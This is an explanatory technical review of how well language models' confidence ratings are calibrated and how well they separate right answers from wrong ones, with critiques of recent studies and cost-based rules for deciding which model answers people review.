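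Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 66% of its MMLU answers. It got 83% of these right, compared with 82% of all its answers. So $r$, the share of right answers rated 100, is 0.67, and $w$, the share of wrong answers rated 100, is 0.62. Its AUROC2 therefore can't be higher than about 0.58. The limits for the other two question sets are 0.63 and 0.64, yet Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79 for this model. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, which is a reason for caution about the paper's smaller effects.

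Rounding confidence can lose a lot of information. With only two levels, the ideal observer's AUROC2 fell from 0.80 to about 0.7. Token probabilities rarely tie, so part of their advantage over stated percentages may come from the finer scale. Even so, someone who has only the percentages still can't tell which of the many answers marked 100 to check first.

In theory, ties don't lower meta-d', which stayed at 2 for the same observer, but they do make the estimate less stable. When most answers share one rating, the few answers with other ratings determine much of the result. Meta-d' can't be estimated if every answer has the same rating. Researchers often add 0.5 to every count to avoid zeros, which can noticeably change a cell that holds only one or two wrong answers.

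### Does a scale from 0 to 20 work better?

Dai and Wang also asked for confidence on other scales. They report that a 0–20 scale gave the best results for all six models and for an older Llama model added as a check. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A 60–100 scale lowered GPT-5.2's M-ratio to 0.69, as its ratings crowded near the top. The preference for round numbers persisted on scales with irregular limits. On a 0–73 scale, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five.

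Dai and Wang's M-ratios differ from ordinary ones. They rescale every confidence rating to run from 0 to 1, then calculate both d' and meta-d' from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95. Their d' therefore doesn't measure skill at the questions, and their meta-d' is closer to the older type 2 d'.

That statistic depends on where the threshold falls among a model's confidence ratings. A rating of 90 out of 100 is not above the 0.90 threshold, but a rating of 19 out of 20 for the same answer is. Such shifts changed the ideal observer's type 2 d' by up to 0.30. The reported gain in meta-d' from the 0–20 scale was 0.03 to 0.12, so a shift in the threshold could account for all of it.

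The improvement in calibration is uncertain too. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equally filled ones. The experiments show that changing the scale changes the scores, so researchers should use the same scale when comparing models. They are weaker evidence that the 0–20 scale elicits more of a model's information about its errors.

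### Pooling across subjects

Researchers usually calculate one figure for a whole test, even if the test covers many subjects. In the earlier case, all of Model C's 90% answers are about geography and all its 40% answers are about law. A new Model F gives the same answers with different confidence.

| Subject | Outcome | Answers | Model C | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Right | 54 | 90% | 50% |
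| Geography | Wrong | 6 | 90% | 40% |
| Law | Right | 16 | 40% | 90% |
| Law | Wrong | 24 | 40% | 80% |
| **AUROC2 within each subject** | | | **0.50** | **1.00** |
| **AUROC2 for the whole test** | | | **0.79** | **0.38** |

Model C's confidence reflects only which subject is easier. A lawyer who asks it only legal questions sees 40% confidence every time and can't tell which answers to check. Model F's confidence separates every error from the correct answers within each subject, but it is too high for law and too low for geography. The pooled figure makes Model C look good and Model F look worse than chance.

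This happens because 1,296 of the 2,100 pairs compare a right answer about geography with a wrong one about law. Model C ranks all of these pairs correctly, and Model F ranks them all the wrong way round. Comparisons across subjects matter more as a test covers more subjects. With six equally large subjects of similar difficulty, they make up five sixths of the pairs.

Pooling can also reverse the ranking of real models. The Atlas divides MMLU into six subject groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher pooled AUROC2 than GPT-5.4 (0.712 versus 0.649), but a lower average across the six groups (0.657 versus 0.695). On natural science, Gemini scores 0.485, about the same as guessing. However, Gemini's run was incomplete and covered only 981 questions.

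The pooled figure suits someone choosing which answers to check from a mixture of subjects, since knowing that the model is weak in law helps with that choice. For a user who works in one field, the figure for that field is more relevant. Researchers who want to know whether a model can recognise individual errors should calculate AUROC2 within each subject and then average the results.

### How much do subjects differ?

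The Atlas found that average AUROC2 across its 33 models was highest in applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the questions. Average accuracy in applied subjects was 83%, the lowest of the six groups, so easier questions don't explain their lead.

The results for individual models are much less dependable. When Cacioli split the questions at random and compared each model's subject profile in the two halves, the typical correlation was 0.16. Half of the model-and-subject combinations had 20 or fewer wrong answers, too few to establish that a given model is worse at spotting its errors in law than in history. Subjects in the same group also had no more similar patterns across models than subjects from different groups, so pooling could affect the figures within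 each group too.

In version 2 of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, confidence was most informative about arts and literature for all four models, and least informative about science and technology for three of them. Llama-3-Instruct's normalised meta-I ranged from 0.162 to 0.326 across subjects. Part of this variation could come from the faulty scorer, if it rejected correct answers more often in some subjects than in others.

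*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a much wider range from tests in which 20 models could keep or withdraw each answer. In one task on learning rules about invented words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers only 8 percentage points more often than right ones. In another, on executive functions such as task switching, the difference was 93 points. But these tasks differ in far more than subject, and Cacioli later found a scoring error in analyses of the same tests.

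### One model in two number formats

Many people run open models in quantised form, which stores the model's internal numbers with less precision to save memory and slightly changes its output. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at roughly five bits per number and at 16 bits.

| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, 16-bit |
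|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts went from the lowest M-ratio to the highest. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio columns and concludes that compression rearranges the model's self-monitoring across subjects. The published values give −0.20, and swapping arts and history in the compressed column, where they differ by only 0.009, would change the correlation to 0.40. A rank correlation across only four subjects is weak evidence for that conclusion.

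The M-ratio was also a poor choice here because the questions were open-ended and all the d' values were below 0.9, where the ratio is unstable. In an earlier test of the same model, in the same compressed format but with different questions, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects (0.788). In the new test it had the highest, so changing the questions was enough to reverse the result.

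Cacioli had relied on the earlier M-ratio, an unstable measure, when choosing science as the subject for training the model to give better confidence. The training doubled the gap between average confidence on right and wrong science answers but didn't improve meta-d'.

AUROC2 ranked the four subjects in the same order in both formats. That is partly luck, because each value has a standard error of about 0.02 and the top three 16-bit values lie within 0.012 of one another. But normalised meta-I gave the same order for this model on different questions in version 2 of the earlier paper, so the order is more likely to be real.

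## What do separate measurements show about recent models?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured calibration and discrimination on the same answers. They found that some confidence signals in real models are well calibrated but poor at picking out errors, while others pick out errors well but are poorly calibrated. Most of this work uses small open models, because researchers can read their token probabilities and internal activations.

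### Similar calibration can hide different discrimination

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli argues that ECE alone can't show whether a model is bad at separating right answers from wrong ones or merely too confident. The study's set-up was much like that of Cacioli's later four-model paper, but with three open models and 168,000 answers. Cacioli treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case in a signal detection model, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence. The distance between the distributions of this evidence for right and wrong answers measures discrimination, and the criterion measures how readily the model is confident.

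On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.089 and Mistral-7B-Instruct had one of 0.112. Llama was slightly better calibrated, but Mistral's curves were further apart. Mistral scored 1.97 and Llama 1.39 on a version of d' that allows the curves to have unequal widths. Cacioli concluded that Mistral was the better discriminator and needed only a different criterion.

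AUROC2 gives the opposite ranking, with 0.773 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. If both curves are normal, AUROC2 equals $\Phi(d_a/\sqrt2)$, where $d_a$ is the distance just described. Mistral's distance of 1.97 would then imply an AUROC2 of 0.92, well above the measured 0.713, so the fitted curves describe its answers poorly. Cacioli warns that sparse bins inflated this distance. Equally filled bins lower it to between 1.45 and 1.59, but that still implies an AUROC2 of about 0.85 or more. A human check also found that the scoring program missed about 30% of right answers. Such errors differed greatly between models in the four-model paper, so the ranking of these two remains uncertain.

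When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, the base version of Llama-3 fell from 59% to 34% accuracy on trivia questions, while its AUROC2 rose from 0.751 to 0.857. High temperatures make a model pick unlikely words more often, which probably adds many low-probability wrong answers that are easy to detect. Better discrimination therefore doesn't always come with greater skill, and researchers should compare models at the same temperature.

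*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gives firmer evidence that calibration can hide differences in discrimination. The researchers compared three confidence signals from five of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. The first was stated confidence, which the models chose from five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The second was agreement among ten sampled answers. The third came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of these right.

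| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. The variance in correctness (the uncertainty term) is 0.202, and stated confidence explains about 16% of it, compared with 31% for agreement among samples. With 842 answers in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated signal would have a reliability term of about 0.002 by chance. The probe and stated confidence are therefore about as well calibrated as this test can detect, and they differ mainly in resolution.

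The low ECE of stated confidence is also largely due to calibration after the fact. The calibrated values stayed at or below 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, close to the base accuracy, much like Model A's constant 70%. The models' own numbers were much higher, with 87% of replies at 90 or above when Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100. In 27% of those cases, the same model passed on the question when a wrong answer would lose it points. Rank correlations between the number, the label and the choice to pass were all below 0.25, so the wording of the request affects which answers seem doubtful.

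### Good discrimination with poor calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models on seven tasks. For the four tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all valid options. For mathematics and trivia, they used a version of P(True), the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

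| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85% | 0.810 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 0.749 | 0.256 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 0.786 | 0.159 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77% | 0.792 | 0.111 |

All five models discriminate fairly well, but their confidence is off by 11 to 26 percentage points on average. In most of them, confidence is usually near zero or near one. The larger Qwen3 model is no better at ranking its answers than the smaller one. Its lower ECE could come entirely from its 7-point higher accuracy, because getting more answers right brings an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its confidence.

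The difference between calibration and discrimination is clearer on single tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, GLM-4 and Gemma 3 12B had nearly the same AUROC2 (0.833 and 0.820) and similar accuracy, but their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.200. GLM-4 was less well calibrated on the three tasks where it judged its own answer, with an average ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.04 on the four tasks with fixed options, although the tasks differed as well as the method.

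Xie and colleagues also found that a small change in how they calculated confidence could greatly improve discrimination. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the raw probability of Gemma 3 4B's answer gave an AUROC2 of 0.457, worse than chance. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the valid options raised the AUROC2 to 0.788. The raw probability discriminates poorly partly because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to words that aren't valid answers, which is weak evidence of whether it prefers the right option.

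Calibration can also differ greatly when discrimination is almost the same. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured two signals for 554 placements by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in an image-based task. The model got 53% of the placements right.

| Signal | Average confidence | AUROC2 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Belief the model stated when asked | 55% | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

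Judging by AUROC2, asking GPT-4.1 for its belief did not produce much better information about its errors, though the ECE or Brier score alone would suggest that it did. Rescaling the token probabilities lowered their ECE to 0.157, about the same as for stated belief. A constant forecast of the 53% base rate would have a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than even the stated belief's.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

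Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to find out what it can report about its answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgement, and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Besides confidence, the scales covered the effort the task took, the model's ability and understanding, and three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness. They reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counted as predicting a right answer.

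Confidence was rarely the best predictor. On the standard tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUROC2 for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but this should add only a point or two because there were around 3,200 answers per model at each difficulty level.

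Effort and ability were usually the best ratings, and the emotional ratings added little. Effort did best on tasks that require reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recalling facts. This makes sense, since a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one. More elaborate prompts for confidence brought it closer to the best ratings. On a subset of tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's ability rating had an AUROC2 of 0.89, and its confidence rating reached 0.88 or 0.89 when the prompt asked for a rating at each step or for several candidate answers.

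Ties near the top of the confidence scale may explain part of effort's advantage, because models may repeat the same answer less often when rating effort. But effort also improved predictions when Bhattacharyya and colleagues added it to a statistical model that already included confidence, so it carried some information that confidence didn't.

The researchers also applied Murphy's split, and on average effort had both the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. The resolution result is easier to interpret, because the calibration error depends partly on how they converted effort ratings into stand-ins for probabilities. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. The pleasantness rating also had a fairly low calibration error, but only because its values stayed close to the average.

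In another experiment, the models could decline hard questions after reflecting on one of these qualities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer everything. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35% after reflecting on confidence and 39% after reflecting on effort. Google's Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved, going from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings before answering did help to predict its errors, so a model's ratings can be informative without affecting what it does.

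The paper's other measure of abstention, the F1 score, is less helpful because, on tasks this hard, a higher score may just mean that the model declined more often. The score combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its wrong answers that it avoided by declining. Claude's best F1 score was 0.594. Declining every question would have given about 0.84, because 72% of its forced answers were wrong.

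### Internal signals and stated confidence

Probes let researchers test whether a model's internal activations contain information about its errors that is missing from its stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models that forecast news events. Two were general-purpose GLM models, and the third was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 trained for forecasting.

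| Model | AUROC2, probe | AUROC2, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The Eternis model's stated confidence ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did, so the probe's only advantage was calibration. Forecasts that the model gave about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% came true 44% of the time. Recalibration could correct most of this overconfidence without access to the model's activations. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated percentages were not corrected using outcomes.

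The GLM models are different because their probes also discriminated better than stated confidence did. Recalibration that preserves order can't close that gap, since it doesn't change how stated confidence ranks the answers. Some of the reasoning texts given to the probes already revealed the answer or the stated probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these texts, the probe's lead in AUROC2 was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The second figure has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, which includes zero, so only GLM-4.5-Air clearly had information about its errors that its stated percentage didn't convey.

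*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports a similar gap across a wider range of models. It covers 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability the model assigned to its chosen letter gave the best calibration and discrimination, and stated percentages had the worst calibration. The average ECE of the letter's probability was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter, but rose to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a verbal hedge and included examples of hedged answers.

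Token probabilities lost their advantage on open questions, which have no answer options. The average token probability had an ECE of 0.537 and an AUROC2 of 0.554, while hedges converted into numbers had an ECE of 0.490 and an AUROC2 of 0.564. Both signals were badly overconfident and only slightly better than chance at finding errors. Token probabilities were probably weak here because they partly reflect an answer's wording.

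The language of the question affected calibration more consistently than discrimination. ECE was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French, and the differences persisted after adjustment for accuracy. Fewer pairs of languages differed significantly on AUROC2.

The ranking of confidence signals on single questions may also change once a user disagrees with the model. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.564 for first answers, while token probability, a probe and P(True) were all near 0.85. After the user tried to persuade the model to change its answer, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and token probability fell to 0.630. The probe's AUROC2 fell to 0.649 because its score reflected whether the model would stick to its answer more than whether the answer was true. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of token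 probability rose from 0.23 to 0.41.

### Is it self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions?

A model can discriminate well just by recognising which questions are difficult for everyone, without any information about its own strengths. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models and six sets of questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each attempt, they asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it could solve the problem. They use "calibration" to mean whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly, so the paper only measures discrimination.

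Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. Suppose Claude expects to solve a question and Gemini doesn't. If these predictions reflect knowledge of their own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. On general knowledge, the correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037. The correlation disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy, which suggests that it came from some models being better than others overall.

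Mathematics was an apparent exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that persisted among models of similar accuracy. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and many of the reasoning models were solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on the definition. Moran and Whiting exclude it because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it, but the distinction wouldn't matter to a user who needs to know whether an answer is right.

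In six of seven cases, the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own confidence, averaged over 20 attempts. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC2 was 0.750 with the group's judgement and 0.622 with its own confidence. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the two were nearly the same, at 0.630 with the group's judgement and 0.632 with its own confidence.

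This comparison is weaker evidence than the pairwise test. Averaging many models removes errors that only one of them makes, so the group's average could predict better even if each model also had some private information. To rule that out, we'd need to test whether adding a model's own confidence to the group's improves the prediction. The yes-or-no format also leaves out a lot, and a judgement made before answering can't use anything the model learns while working on the answer, such as that several of its attempts disagree.

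Some of the missing information may be in the model's text. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the number of hedges and self-corrections. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the classifier scored 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the model's own judgement. The classifier had the advantage of training on known outcomes, but its higher score shows that the model's final "yes" or "no" left out useful information.

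Other results suggest that models have some knowledge of their own particular limits. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could use their confidence strategically, without relying on self-reports. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of this ability, though it was limited and depended on context. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own effort, ability and confidence mostly still predicted errors after adjusting for an outside rating of each task's difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, as we'd expect if the rating partly reflects the model. However, an outside difficulty rating is a cruder control than the judgements of 20 models on each question, so these findings don't refute the pairwise result.

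### How new are the models in these studies?

*Beyond Confidence* covers the most recent proprietary models that have had both calibration and discrimination measured on a broad set of tasks: GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Moran and Whiting tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only for discrimination.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.90. The figure measures skill at the type 1 task, which was to rank 200 cases by how likely they were to end in a finding of a violation. It isn't an AUROC2, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was more confident in its correct judgements than in its wrong ones. A simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.831 on the same cases.

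None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Accuracy affects both ECE and AUROC2, so we can't apply the older figures to these more capable models.

### What training changes

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data and measured calibration and discrimination before and after. The three methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards it for good answers; and DPO, which trains it to prefer the better of two answers.

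| Version | Accuracy | AUROC2 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination. On trivia questions, ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC2 rose from 0.829 to 0.908 even though accuracy fell slightly, so higher accuracy can't explain the gains. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers, so the gains may not extend to other tasks.

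The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the ECE of both models improved. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, so higher accuracy explains nearly all of the improvement. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so something else contributed. DPO did make discrimination worse, while GRPO left it about the same. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how such training affects a model that hasn't had it before.

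In the multilingual study, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally improved discrimination but worsened calibration when confidence was measured by token probabilities or agreement among samples. It improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges, partly because tuned models were better at following the requested format.

Some developers now reward calibration directly. A method called RLCR gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC2 didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

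They trace the problem to the model's habits before training. Fewer than 5% of its confidence ratings were below 50%, and reinforcement learning can reward only ratings that the model actually tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of choosing rating $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all ratings. The push towards that rating during training is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and a model gives it a confidence rating of 95% in 98 of 100 attempts and 50% in the other two. The expected squared error is 0.4525 for the 95% rating and 0.25 for the 50% rating, which is 0.198 below the model's average. The push towards the 50% rating in training is this gap times the rating's frequency, or only 0.02 × 0.198 = 0.004. If the model used the two ratings equally often, the push would be 0.05, about 13 times as large. A model can therefore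 lower its ECE by shifting between a few high ratings without learning to give doubtful answers low ones.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model produces 50 answers to each question, and each answer's target confidence is halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% are right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones should learn the average target, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the share that are right. A model that could distinguish them perfectly should give 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, so these targets are too cautious for it, and the later reinforcement learning has to correct them.

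CalibSFT also balances the examples so that the model trains on every confidence level equally often. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods. They report that adding it improved both calibration and discrimination with all five, across 16 sets of questions, while accuracy stayed similar.

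Sarfati and colleagues examined another method, DCPO, which trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately. They tested Qwen3-8B with and without DCPO training on competition mathematics, comparing probes of the model's activations with the best signal available without a probe. The probe ranked answers better in both models, with a lead in AUROC2 of 0.14 without the training (0.894 against 0.752) and 0.06 with it (0.929 against 0.865). The best ECE without a probe was 0.270 for the untrained model and 0.125 for the trained one, and the latter was slightly better than the probe's 0.143. Training may not account for the whole difference between the models, because they answered under different prompts and the best ECE without a probe came from token probability in one and stated confidence in the other.

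## Which property matters more when a rule decides what gets reviewed?

People who use a model's answers often can't check all of them. They can set a rule that accepts an answer automatically if the model's confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a person for review. Calibration and discrimination both affect how well such a rule works, but which matters more depends on how the rule chooses the answers to review.

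### Weighing a review against a missed error

Suppose that a review costs $R$, that a wrong answer nobody reviews costs $L$, and that reviewers correct every error they see. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average and reviewing it costs $R$. Review is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p>\frac{R}{L}$$

C. K. Chow worked out the theory of such rules in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters. Weather forecasters use the same comparison to decide when a forecast justifies taking precautions, and call $R/L$ the cost–loss ratio.

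If a review costs 1 and a missed error costs 5, the rule sends an answer to a reviewer when its chance of being wrong is above 20%, meaning the model's confidence in it is below 80%. The table applies this rule to Models A, B and C, which each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Model | Answers reviewed | Errors missed | Total cost | Cost after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
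| B | 0 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 70 | 70 |

Model B costs the most at first because its confidence is never below 98%, so the rule accepts all its answers, including the 30 wrong ones. After recalibration, those 30 have 0% confidence, and the rule sends only them to a reviewer. Model A was calibrated from the start, but the rule can't save any reviews because Model A gives every answer the same confidence.

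The rule can work without full calibration, as long as each answer's confidence is on the correct side of the cutoff. If a missed error cost 75, the cutoff would be about 98.7%, which is between Model B's two confidence levels. Model B would then cost 30 without recalibration.

Another option is to leave the confidences alone and try several cutoffs on labelled data to find the one with the lowest cost. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) did this for a simple word-frequency classifier that routes support tickets to one of eight departments. With the same costs of 1 and 5, the average cost per ticket on the labelled data was 0.537 at the theoretical cutoff of 80% and 0.461 at a cutoff of 60%. Lowering the cutoff could reduce the cost only if more than 80% of the predictions with confidence between 60% and 80% were right, so the classifier was underconfident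 in that range. On new tickets, the average cost was 0.472 with the 60% cutoff, compared with 0.763 when every prediction was accepted.

Gupta also tested language models on 1,000 of the tickets. With a few examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave 100% confidence on every ticket and got 45.9% right. Without recalibration, the rule would accept every answer, at an average cost of 2.7 per ticket. Recalibration lowered every score to 48%, so the rule would send every ticket to a person, at a cost of 1. Calibration therefore cut the cost by more than half, even though the scores were still identical and couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

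### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers also miss errors, which makes reviewing less worthwhile. If a share $r$ of answers is still wrong after review, reviewing an answer costs $R+rL$ on average. The condition for review then becomes

$$1-p>r+\frac{R}{L}$$

as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows. With $r$ at 10% and the same costs as before, the confidence cutoff drops from 80% to 70%. Reviewing all of Model A's answers would now cost 150, the same as accepting them all. Model C's cost would rise from 70 to 90.

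A reviewer that is less accurate than the model overall can still raise accuracy if it reviews only the answers the model is least confident in. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) used a larger model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, as the reviewer. The small model got 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts right, and Gemma got 87.5%. Passing the small model's least confident 10% of answers to Gemma raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, but passing on the least confident half lowered it to 87.7%. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state that, in general, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the reviewed answers.

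### A fixed number of reviews

Many teams can review only a fixed number of answers, whatever the model's confidence. They can start with the least confident answer and work upwards. With 30 reviews and ties broken at random, they would catch 9 of Model A's 30 errors on average, 18 of Model C's and all 30 of Model B's.

Calibration doesn't affect this result because only the order of the answers matters. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three sizes of a language model that makes decisions in a single step. The largest had a higher ECE, which means worse calibration, but was the best at setting aside its doubtful answers. When each model dropped its least confident 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 94.7% for the largest and 92.5% for the smallest. The largest model's greater overall accuracy explains part of this lead, but it also ranked first on a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

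Calibration matters for deciding how many reviews to do. With costs of 1 and 5, the best number of reviews is 30 for Model B, 40 for Model C and 100 for Model A, and we can't work out these numbers from the order of the answers alone.

The most doubtful answers also aren't always the best ones to review, because some errors are harder to fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test with 720 answers, of which 360 were wrong and only 144 could be reviewed. Choosing answers by risk of error alone found nearly as many wrong ones as a method that also considered how easy they were to correct, but only about 43 of those errors could be fixed from the available evidence, compared with 102 for the other method. Park and colleagues planted the errors and decided by rule which types were fixable, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real reviewers.

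### The case for discrimination

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that poor discrimination is the main obstacle to eliminating false answers. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they don't know. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones.

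They illustrate this with a simulated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC2 of 0.71. To get the error rate down to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC2 of 0.85, it still discards about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the studies they surveyed, most AUROC2 values for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85.

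The simulation drew 25,000 confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and then recalibrated them. Calibration was therefore nearly perfect, and poor discrimination caused the whole loss. The problem is worse than it appears from the headline number, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Out of 100 questions, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and withholds the other 59, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Reducing that to 5% with the same two distributions would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

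If a person reviews the withheld answers, though, no correct answers are lost. The 59 reviews catch 20 of the 25 errors. Counting 1 for each review and 5 for each missed error, the total loss is 84, compared with 125 for accepting everything and 100 for reviewing everything. Confidence at this level of discrimination therefore reduces the loss only modestly.

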